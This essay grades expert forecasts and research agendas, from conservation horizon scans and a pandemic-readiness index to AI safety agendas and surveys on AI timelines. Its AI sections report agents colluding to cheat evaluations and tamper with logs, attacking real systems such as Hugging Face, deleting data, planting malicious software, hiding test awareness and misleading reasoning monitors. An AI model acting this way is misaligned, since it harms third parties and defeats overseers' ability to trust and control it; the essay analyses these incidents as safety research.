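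- The panel met in Cambridge in September to discuss the 41 issues, with two members assigned to criticise each one. Members then scored them again, and the 15 with the highest average scores went through.
- After an email discussion, the panel dropped one issue and took the next on the list.

Under this scoring system, a danger everyone knows about gets a 1, however serious it is, so the result was not a list of the greatest threats to wildlife. Some of the issues were opportunities rather than threats. The 15 were microplastics, nanosilver in wastewater, synthetic meat, artificial life, particles sprayed into the stratosphere to cool the planet, biochar (charcoal dug into soil), environmental sensing with mobile phones, loss of oxygen in the oceans, changes in denitrifying bacteria, volcanoes under melting ice, lionfish invading the Atlantic, species crossing the Arctic, moving species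 to cooler places, the side effects of paying countries to protect forests, and foreign purchases of farmland. The panel did not rank them and acknowledged that a different team might have chosen different issues.

### What the ten-year review found

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on all 15 issues, counted mentions of each in scientific papers and the news before and after 2009, and scored them in a Delphi-style round. They judged that five issues had become widespread in prominence and effects, six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect and three had not emerged.

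The realisation rate is 33% if only the top group counts and 73% if the moderate group is included. The 73% rate is close to those for Japan's surveys and the engineering challenges, probably more because graders readily give partial credit than because the experts had equal foresight.

Eight of the nine people who wrote the review had also helped to write the original list. They were willing to record failures, but Sutherland and Ockendon's summary somewhat overstates the result. It says that "almost all" of the issues had grown in importance, when 11 out of 15 had.

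Counting articles also has a weakness, because researchers publish more papers every year on most subjects. A fair test would compare the issues the panel chose with the 46 it rejected, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

The failure that Sutherland and Ockendon mention is the warning about denitrifying bacteria, which live in estuary mud and turn nitrogen from fertiliser and sewage into harmless gas. Researchers had found that the mud in Narragansett Bay, Rhode Island, had begun adding nitrogen to the water instead of removing it. The panel warned that the same might be happening elsewhere, but the evidence came largely from that one bay. By contrast, lionfish had already spread through most of the northern Caribbean by 2009 and were almost five times as dense in the Bahamas as in the Red Sea, where they are native. Sutherland and Ockendon conclude from ten years of scans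 that specific issues such as lionfish do better than vague ones. But the bacteria were a specific issue too, and the lionfish warning had the advantage of describing an invasion that was already under way.

The review did not look for issues that the scans had missed. Two plausible omissions are a fungus biologists identified in 2013 that nearly wiped out fire salamanders in the Netherlands, and the collapse of insect numbers, which became a public issue in 2017 when researchers reported that the mass of flying insects in German nature reserves had fallen by three-quarters in 27 years. An annual scan can pick up missed issues in later years, so omissions matter less than they would in a list that stands for decades. Sutherland and Ockendon say the biggest gap in their recruitment has been people who understand new technologies well.

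### Microplastics

Microplastics are the scan's most famous success. The 2009 entry reported that world production of plastic resins had grown about 25-fold in 40 years and that less than 5% of the material was recovered. The rest was breaking into tiny fragments that animals could swallow, along with pollutants that stick to them. The effect on wildlife was "poorly understood", but the panel saw considerable potential for harm.

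Scientists had reported small plastic fragments in the sea since the 1970s and had called them microplastics since 2004, but the issue was still new to many conservationists. In a 2010 survey of about a dozen conservation organisations, 77% had not heard of it. The panel passed a finding from one group of experts to another that needed it, which is a more modest achievement than predicting a new danger but probably more useful.

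The prediction that microplastics would become a bigger issue was clearly right. The United States passed a law against plastic microbeads in rinse-off cosmetics in 2015, and Britain's ban took effect in 2018. According to *The Impact of Microplastics in Food and Drugs on Human Health*, researchers have found microplastics in seafood, sea salt and drinks, and have reported about 150 aquatic species swallowing them. But the review still describes the toxicity as "potential", much as the panel did in 2009. The prediction is a full success if judged on whether microplastics became a major concern, but it is too early to judge it on how much damage they have done to wildlife populations.

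The scan may also have had some influence. The charity Fauna & Flora International has said it developed its work on marine microplastics in response to earlier scans, although the staff member who said so was on the panel that year. Other groups were campaigning too, and microbeads are only a small part of the problem. Most microplastics come from sources such as tyres, clothing and larger litter.

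Seeing how others react to a warning can influence an organisation as much as the warning itself. *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* describes a trial in which conservation organisations said how they would respond to 15 issues from a scan, then saw one another's answers. On eight of the issues, a substantial proportion then decided to do more. They may have learned from the others or not wanted to be left behind.

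The budget is only £9,000 a year, so even a scan that produced one useful warning in a decade could be good value.

### Later look-backs

The scans continue every year, and *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* is one of many that apply the method to a single country. The organisers of the annual scans have also tightened the method by using median ranks instead of average scores, giving members the issues in different orders because people tire of scoring, and challenging any issue that more than 55% of the panel already know.

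Sutherland and colleagues' reviews of their old lists have become less strict. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025* (Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues) reviews the 2015 list but concentrates on issues "correctly identified as increasing in impact", so it gives no way to calculate a success rate. It cites electric cars as having far exceeded projections. The projection was that 2% of the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020. The review compares this with electric cars' share of sales that year, about 5%, but they made up only about 1% of cars on the road. If the 2% meant all cars, as the wording suggests, the projection was too high for 2020, although sales have since risen sharply.

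In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues discuss six issues from the 2016 list. One was the danger that melting ice would open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents this for at least 16 years. The fishing fleets never came, so nobody can say how much harm the agreement prevented. The 2016 list deserves little credit for it, because the five countries around the ocean had already declared in July 2015 that they would keep their own boats out. Sutherland and colleagues accept that they cannot determine whether listing an issue changed what happened to it.

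### Ranking countries before a pandemic

The *Global Health Security Index* (2019) ranked 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity, published it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit in October, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of Covid-19. Its funders included the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy.

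A panel of experts from 13 countries guided the index, according to *Inaugural Global Health Security Index*, an article from NACCHO, the association of American local health departments. Researchers answered 140 questions about each country, grouped into 34 indicators and six categories, such as detecting outbreaks, responding quickly and treating the sick. They used only published information, so a government got credit for a plan it had put online even if no one had tried it.

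The United States came first in the inaugural Global Health Security Index with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom came second, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. The average score was just over 40. The organisers' announcement was headlined *Inaugural Global Health Security Index finds no country prepared* on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's site. In February 2020, President Donald Trump nevertheless held up a chart of the results at a press conference to show that the United States was the best prepared country in the world.

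By that July the United States had recorded more Covid-19 deaths than any other country, and Britain had one of the highest death rates.

### Did better-prepared countries do worse?

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the scores with countries' deaths per million people in the first half of 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a useful measure of readiness should have produced a clearly negative one. This correlation was weak and, if anything, suggested that countries rated as better prepared had more deaths. The World Health Organization's own readiness scores also had a positive correlation with deaths, at 0.37.

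Part of the explanation is that well-prepared countries are better at counting their dead. In an invented example, country A scores 80, loses 1,000 people per million and records 95% of the deaths. Country B scores 40, loses 1,200 per million and records 50%. The official death rates are 950 per million for A and 600 for B, so A appears to have done much worse. Rich countries also have older populations, and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people.

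*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both problems and for countries' incomes. The table gives the difference in death rates associated with a 10% higher score, 300 days after each country's first reported case.

| Deaths counted | Difference in death rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| As officially reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
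| Corrected for missing deaths | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

The correlation between index scores and deaths also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across the larger EU countries and Britain it was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. The virus reached well-connected western countries first and hit much of eastern Europe hardest the following winter. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, also attributed the early results largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

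So the apparent harm from preparation was almost certainly a statistical artifact, but it is less clear how much preparation helped. A 2022 Lancet study of 177 countries by Thomas Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for age, and found no meaningful link between readiness scores and infection or fatality rates. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, but the team included Jennifer Nuzzo, who had helped to lead the index, and staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Researchers can reasonably make these corrections in many ways, and those disappointed by a first result have a motive to keep trying others. It seems most likely that preparation helped modestly.

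### Having a capacity and using it

A modest benefit would still not explain the American result. The organisers had measured resources such as laboratories, trained staff and written plans, but they could not measure whether leaders would use them promptly or whether the public would cooperate. In February 2020 the United States had some of the world's best laboratories but hardly any working tests, because the official kits were faulty and regulations delayed the alternatives. New Zealand, which had ranked 35th, closed its borders in March and had very few deaths that year, though being a remote group of islands made this easier.

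Averaging hides such weaknesses. A country that scores 95 in five equally weighted categories and 20 in the sixth averages 82.5, close to the American score. That average is a fair summary if strength in one category can make up for weakness in another. But if the sixth category is the willingness to act, the 20 may matter more than all the other scores. The 2019 data did contain a warning of this kind, since the United States ranked 175th for access to healthcare, but that was one of 34 indicators. The second edition, in December 2021, again ranked the United States first.

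### Britain's plan for influenza

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. The report concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The country's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was for influenza.

The categories in the government's risk assessments contributed greatly to this. The 2017 public version listed pandemic influenza, with up to 750,000 possible deaths, separately from emerging infectious diseases, with up to 100. Covid-19 belonged in the second category, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Anyone who used the document to allocate money or attention would reasonably have given nearly all of it to influenza.

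The label also determined the response. Influenza passes between people within two or three days, which leaves little time to trace contacts, and the 2011 strategy advised that trying to stop a new strain would waste resources. Planners therefore concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. They had no large-scale testing and tracing system, although South Korea showed in early 2020 that such a system could hold back a coronavirus. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, told the Inquiry that nobody in a 2016 influenza exercise had asked how to prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths.

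Hallett puts some of the blame on how Britain organised its expert advice. Advisers lacked the freedom to dissent, few outsiders challenged them, and "groupthink" often undermined their advice. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not question it enough. The advisers were well qualified, and choosing more eminent ones would not have helped. Hallett recommended bringing in outsiders to challenge the advice, and planning for a range of scenarios for each danger instead of a single worst case.

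Influenza had caused four pandemics in the previous hundred or so years, while the two dangerous coronaviruses discovered since 2000 had together killed fewer than 2,000 people. The Inquiry accepted that giving priority to influenza was understandable, but criticised planners for in effect excluding everything else.

### Preparing for the last disaster

British planners were thinking about past influenza pandemics, and the index was designed with Ebola in mind. Its announcement cited an Ebola outbreak then under way in Congo, five years after an epidemic in West Africa had led the UN Security Council to hold a crisis meeting. Ebola does most damage where hospitals and laboratories are weak, so an index that measured their strength would naturally put rich countries at the top. The conservation scans began with biofuels. In each case the experts answered sensibly within categories that an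 earlier event had suggested.

Learning from the last disaster works well when the next one resembles it. After an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in 2015, South Korea changed its laws so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. It was much better prepared for Covid-19 in 2020 than Britain was, partly because it had experienced a more similar disease.

The categories also depend partly on what is easy to measure. Researchers can look up whether a government has published a plan, but not whether it will act on it. They can count articles about microplastics more easily than the animals that microplastics kill. Once people have a number, they tend to use it in place of an answer to the harder question.

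The conservationists' rule against familiar issues is one defence, but it also excludes serious dangers that are already well known. In 2025, during record cuts for science and conservation, members of the panel submitted six issues about the political upheaval in funding. The organisers ruled all six out of scope because the changes were already happening and widely known. That was correct for a horizon scan, but anyone who took its 15 issues for the main dangers to wildlife would be badly misled.

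Another defence is to describe a danger by what it does instead of what it is called, much as Apreda and colleagues recommend for medical devices. British planners could have asked about "an infection that spreads through the air, often before people feel ill, with no vaccine for a year". That description covers both influenza and a coronavirus, and it raises questions about testing, masks and isolation. A broader description makes planning harder because it doesn't point to a particular drug to stockpile, which may be why officials prefer a disease with a name. Whoever writes the categories for a ranking of AI risks must also choose between naming dangers and describing their effects.

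## 2015 to 2026: research agendas for AI and AI safety

AI researchers have mainly used research agendas to describe the dangers they expect. A research agenda lists problems that its authors want a field to work on. It resembles a challenge list, but its readers are mostly other researchers, and its authors often plan to do some of the work themselves. General AI agendas cover what machines should become able to do, while safety agendas cover how to stop them from doing harm.

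### General agendas

In December 2014 Stanford University launched the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence to assess the field periodically. Its first report, on AI and life in 2030, came out in September 2016. Grosz and Stone (2018) explain in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that the report's panel examined eight areas of city life that AI was already starting to affect, including transport, health care, education and home robots, and hoped to start conversations about them.

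The panel expected self-driving vehicles to be commonplace soon. Ten years later, driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but most people still drive themselves. The panel was right that language research was moving towards systems that could hold a conversation. But, like Japan's survey committees, it divided its forecasts into separate areas, and a single language model now works in several of them.

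The panel also found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and thought it unlikely that machines would have lasting goals of their own in the near future. Taken literally, that has held up, because the agents that caused trouble in 2026 were pursuing tasks that people had given them. But a reader in 2016 could have taken it as a reason not to worry about agents at all. Later panels can at least correct earlier ones. A new panel reported in 2021, and the study's leaders set out ten further priorities in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024).

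The computer scientists Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman led the next big American agenda, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019). They worked for the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which organises such exercises for American computer scientists, and for AAAI, an association of AI researchers. Three workshops supplied the priorities:

- integrated intelligence, which meant combining skills such as reasoning and perception in one system;
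- meaningful interaction between people and machines;
- self-aware learning, which meant robust systems that can judge their own uncertainty.

OpenAI had announced GPT-2 six months earlier. This language model was trained only to predict the next word on web pages, but it could write plausible paragraphs and translate a little. None of the roadmap's three themes was about making such models larger. In 2020, OpenAI built one more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, and skills that the roadmap had treated as separate problems began to improve together.

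The roadmap was more accurate about who would have the resources. It recommended that the government provide national research centres and shared computing because academics could not match the companies' resources. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds the CCC, announced its first AI institutes in 2020 and a trial of shared computing in 2024. The NSF had invited applications for the institutes only two months after the roadmap came out, so it was probably already planning them.

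### The 2025 survey on scaling

By 2025 the leading companies' main strategy was scaling, which means training models with more computing power and data. AAAI (2025) convened a panel that covered 17 topics, from hardware to geopolitics, with ethics and safety combined into one. Of the 475 people it surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

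Academics made up 67% of the respondents (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*), and only 19% worked for companies (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). Few academics can afford to train the largest models, so they have a professional interest in believing that the field needs new ideas. People at companies that have spent billions on scaling have the opposite interest, so a survey with the proportions reversed might well have produced a different majority.

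The survey asked about all current approaches, but The Decoder's headline narrowed this to language models. The survey set no date or test for AGI. It is also unclear what counts as scaling a current approach, because companies have changed their training methods while making models bigger.

Events since then count against the majority view but don't settle the question. AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that new models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Respondents who expected progress to stall have been wrong so far, but the view that AGI would need some further invention hasn't been refuted and could remain unrefuted for years.

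TechSpot quotes one contributor, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, criticising the vast investment in scaling when nobody had made a comparable effort to understand the systems. His criticism is about priorities, so it would not be wrong just because scaling worked.

### Safety agendas of 2015 and 2016

Russell had helped write the first widely supported safety agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). It came from a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, held in January 2015. The agenda covered economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. It divided the technical work into checking that a system meets its specification, choosing the right specification, keeping intruders out, and keeping people able to correct the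 system. It presented these as examples, not a complete list.

Almost any AI failure fits under one of those four headings, so they were hard to get wrong. That breadth also makes their influence hard to trace. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) presents many of its research directions as approaches to the 2015 priorities, but the same could be said of most safety research. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the priorities. Signing took little effort, so the funding is better evidence of influence. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and in July 2015 it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

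Six researchers from Google, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI were far more specific. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, picked five problems that were ready for experiments, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- **Reward hacking.** It earns points when it sees no mess, so it shuts its eyes.
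- **Scalable oversight.** Nobody has time to check everything it throws away, which might include somebody's phone.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It uses harsh methods that it learned on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) predicted that its five problems would matter more as AI systems became more autonomous. It described each problem by what goes wrong rather than by a particular technology, which helped the list stay relevant. In 2016 the leading systems played video games and Go. Language models later replaced them at the centre of the field, and most of the five problems still applied.

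### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour with two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

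OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. It found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, and published them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It later found a fourth. In all four, Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had connected it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case in August. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and in nine of 43 test runs Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

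These incidents show what can happen, but are a poor guide to how often it does. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, whereas Anthropic's widest search found only its four known incidents in some 481 million records. Anthropic had asked for attacks in its tests and had switched off the usual safeguards. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Chris Olah, who helped to found it, also co-wrote the 2016 list, and the company's reports are part of the evidence for judging that list. The reports are easier to believe because they embarrass the company.

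### Side effects

Agents in ordinary use do cause this kind of damage. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he told it to change nothing. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

The main remedy in 2016 was to subtract a penalty from the robot's score for changing its surroundings. In the simplest version, the penalty grows with the difference between the office's current state and its starting state. Amodei and colleagues saw that this fails when someone moves a chair, because the robot can then improve its score by dragging the chair back. It works better to compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, because the chair would have moved anyway. But doing nothing can also be dangerous, for instance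 when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalising an agent's influence over its surroundings, measured in bits, and found a flaw in this too. A robot that can cut off power to a million homes with one switch has two options, or one bit. A robot that can separately switch eight desk lamps has 256 combinations, or eight bits, so this measure would rank the second robot as more dangerous.

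*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes some progress in small simulated worlds. Real agents that understand language have a fair idea of what counts as a vase, but they turned out to have a different difficulty. Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. When Anthropic reran the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often once investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

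Newer models do better, but the problem remains unsolved. In a simulated version of the episode, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors behaved similarly in about 30% of tests.

### Reward hacking

The closest match was to a problem Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, in which an agent interferes with the sensor that counts its points. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents found within four hours a cheat that worked throughout the test, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it and tried to tamper with its logs. Amodei and colleagues did not describe hundreds of agents working on this together.

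SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* calls the whole operation "reward hacking". Strictly, the term refers to gaming the reward used to train a system, and these agents were being tested. There are many clearer cases. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that passed a programmer's tests without solving the underlying problem.

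One proposed defence was a trip wire, a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, but Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable agent might see through it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reported something similar in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, where they found cases of Claude Opus 4.6 recognising a test without saying so. Reward hacking is also not close to being solved, since Anthropic says that reducing it gets harder as models advance.

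### Scalable oversight

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) contributed most here. Amodei and colleagues suggested training one model to predict how people would judge a result, then using its predictions when no person was available. In 2017 Paul Christiano and Amodei, with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained such a model by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. About 900 comparisons were enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. Companies later used the method to turn language models into chatbots.

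Training AI on people's ratings has a weakness that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described in 2016. A person can quickly report being pleased, but may be pleased with bad work. For an office-cleaning robot, the paper's example of a signal that is easy to collect was "does the user seem happy when they see the office?" In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, after giving weight to their thumbs-up ratings during training.

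The problem has also grown much larger. At ten minutes per record, one person would need about 40,000 working years to read Anthropic's 481 million records. Anthropic used software to pick out 9.2 million of them and had Claude review those. But a monitor that read Mythos 5's written reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning persuaded it that the surroundings were simulated. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

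### Exploration and unfamiliar situations

Safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the five problems in 2016, but it has mattered least. Language models learn mainly from text and simulated tasks, so they seldom need to try dangerous actions in the real world. Amodei and colleagues had listed simulation among the possible remedies, but developers adopted it chiefly because it is cheap, and it protects people only while the simulation is isolated from real systems.

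Distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it is used in, is common in products. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gave the example of a confident but wrong medical diagnosis. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that a widely used program for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of the cases at their hospital, although its developer had reported much better results elsewhere.

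One standard correction gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new situation. If p₀(x) is how often a situation x occurs in training and p\*(x) is how often it occurs in use, each example gets the weight p\*(x)/p₀(x). Suppose 10% of a car's training images show night and the car will drive at night half the time. Night images get a weight of 5 and day images about 0.56. If only one training image in 10,000 shows night, the night weight is 5,000, and a few unusual images can determine the result. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given image stays the same, which nobody can check without new labelled data. Developers have made more progress by training on a much wider range of examples.

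An incident can move from one heading to another as investigators learn more. In July, Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. If so, the models had misread an unfamiliar situation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time, were much more likely to recognise a real system. This later account puts the incident closer to the broken vase.

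### The score for 2016

| Problem | Found in deployed systems? | Solved by late 2026? | Did the examples resemble real cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Yes | No | Partly; some agents could describe the harm |
| Reward hacking | Yes | No | Closely, apart from the cooperation |
| Scalable oversight | Yes | Partly | Closely |
| Safe exploration | Hardly | Mostly avoided | No |
| Distributional shift | Yes | Partly | Closely |

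Four out of five is a better realisation rate than any of the longer technology lists achieved, but the test was easier. All five problems already existed in 2016. The paper mentions game-playing programs that exploited glitches and speech recognisers that were confidently wrong in noisy rooms. Anyone who predicted "no change" would have expected such problems to persist. The bolder prediction, that they would grow with autonomy, was correct. It held even though training by reward, on which much of the paper depends, seemed less central to AI around 2020. Companies later returned to this kind of training to make language models better at reasoning and at acting as agents.

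The omissions are larger. Amodei and colleagues covered only accidents and said they were leaving out security, privacy, fairness and economics. That was reasonable for a paper, but many later writers used its five headings as a description of AI safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still presents them, alongside a broader 2022 survey that added monitoring and effects on society. None of the five covers deliberate misuse, which is listed first among the urgent priorities in the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

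### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combines proposals from the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen earlier agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It was meant to include the topics that participants suggested, and it groups them under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

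Broad agreement among rival companies and governments is useful in itself, particularly when it includes both Americans and Chinese. But it is weaker evidence that the priorities are right than one might expect from the number of participants, because many of them had helped write the documents the agenda drew on. Russell and Max Tegmark, who wrote the 2015 priorities with one other person, sat on the steering committee for the 2026 edition.

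That edition followed a second meeting in May 2026. Its contributors had seen enough misuse and malfunction to conclude that prevention was not enough, so they added society's ability to withstand failures as a fourth main heading. They also singled out the need to prevent and withstand misuse, make openly downloadable models safer, and test models that can tell when they are being tested. A companion report on agents included the stability of groups of agents among its ten principles. This choice was timely, since the meeting took place two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but agents were already an obvious subject.

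The 2026 edition still includes too many priorities to settle how to divide a budget. They range from screening DNA orders to the mental health of chatbot users, and it doesn't compare their value, something a separate 2025 survey of specialists tried to do. But it does sometimes identify where research is not the main obstacle. On images of child abuse, for example, the contributors consider the science fairly mature and want companies to adopt common standards. They also think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Anthropic likewise believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A list of research problems can easily draw attention away from such ordinary precautions.

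### An agenda that its own authors changed

The five problems of 2016 did not include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, though Olah became its best-known advocate. His team at Anthropic aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) included priorities that Olah and four colleagues wrote as the team was growing. In April 2025 Amodei set the field a goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027.

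On 3 December 2026 the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it had shifted to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because a complete explanation proved difficult and partly because the need became urgent. People investigating misbehaving models want to know what happened inside the models, and newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read the reasoning may catch less.

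The team has instead developed a method, described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which one language model turns a pattern of internal activity into a written description and another tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. The two models are trained together to make the rebuilt pattern match the original. This rewards informative descriptions but does not directly reward true ones, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence, so Amodei's goal is still some way off.

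*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. The two teams follow each other's work and face similar commercial pressures, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their decisions are still evidence about tractability that an outside panel would have struggled to get, because the people who gave up the more ambitious aim had spent years on it and had reason to defend it. The risk is that companies now favour whatever helps with their next model, and that nobody pursues the complete explanation long enough to learn whether it was possible.

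### Recruiting people or predicting the future

One objection to this grading is that the agendas were meant to attract people to a subject and organise their work. Much of the record supports it. Grosz and Stone wanted to prompt discussion, and Russell and colleagues offered examples. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also succeeded in attracting people. It gave students experiments they could run, and people were still organising their work around its headings years later. How much it contributed to the field's growth is unclear, since AI safety would surely have grown after ChatGPT anyway, and several of its authors went on to lead the research they had recommended.

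But an agenda that attracts people also directs their time. Someone who spent three years on safe exploration for robots because a list recommended it has good reason to care whether the problem turned up. The wish to recruit can also affect which problems an agenda includes. Amodei and colleagues avoided extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines because they thought these encouraged imprecise speculation. That probably made the paper more acceptable to mainstream researchers in 2016, but it may also have left readers less prepared for agents that recognise tests or organise themselves on a message board.

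An agenda can organise work and still be specific enough to grade. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the wording of old goals after the company completes or changes them. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027, expressed "moderate confidence" of success, and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. Anthropic chose the goal and judged whether it had met it, so outsiders should want to see the evidence, but they can at least tell what the company promised and by when.

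## 2016 to 2026: how well experts have forecast AI progress

Any ranking of AI risks depends on assumptions about how soon AI will have the abilities involved. Researchers have collected expert forecasts of AI progress since 2016, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance*, 2017). Grace's team mainly asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately asked the same about every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the third round of the survey, held in autumn 2023, and compares it with the earlier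 ones.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that they can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years closer the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The estimates seem to follow the news, much as the number of AI topics did in Japan's surveys. A review from April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still relied on the 2023 survey for researchers' dates.

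Researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 69 to 104 years after they could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This gap is harder to explain, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they suggest several possible reasons. Before answering about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have made them think of specific difficulties. Some may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only what machines could do. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

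Respondents also named a job they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics. AI researchers know what makes such work hard, but they may also overrate the difficulty of their own jobs.

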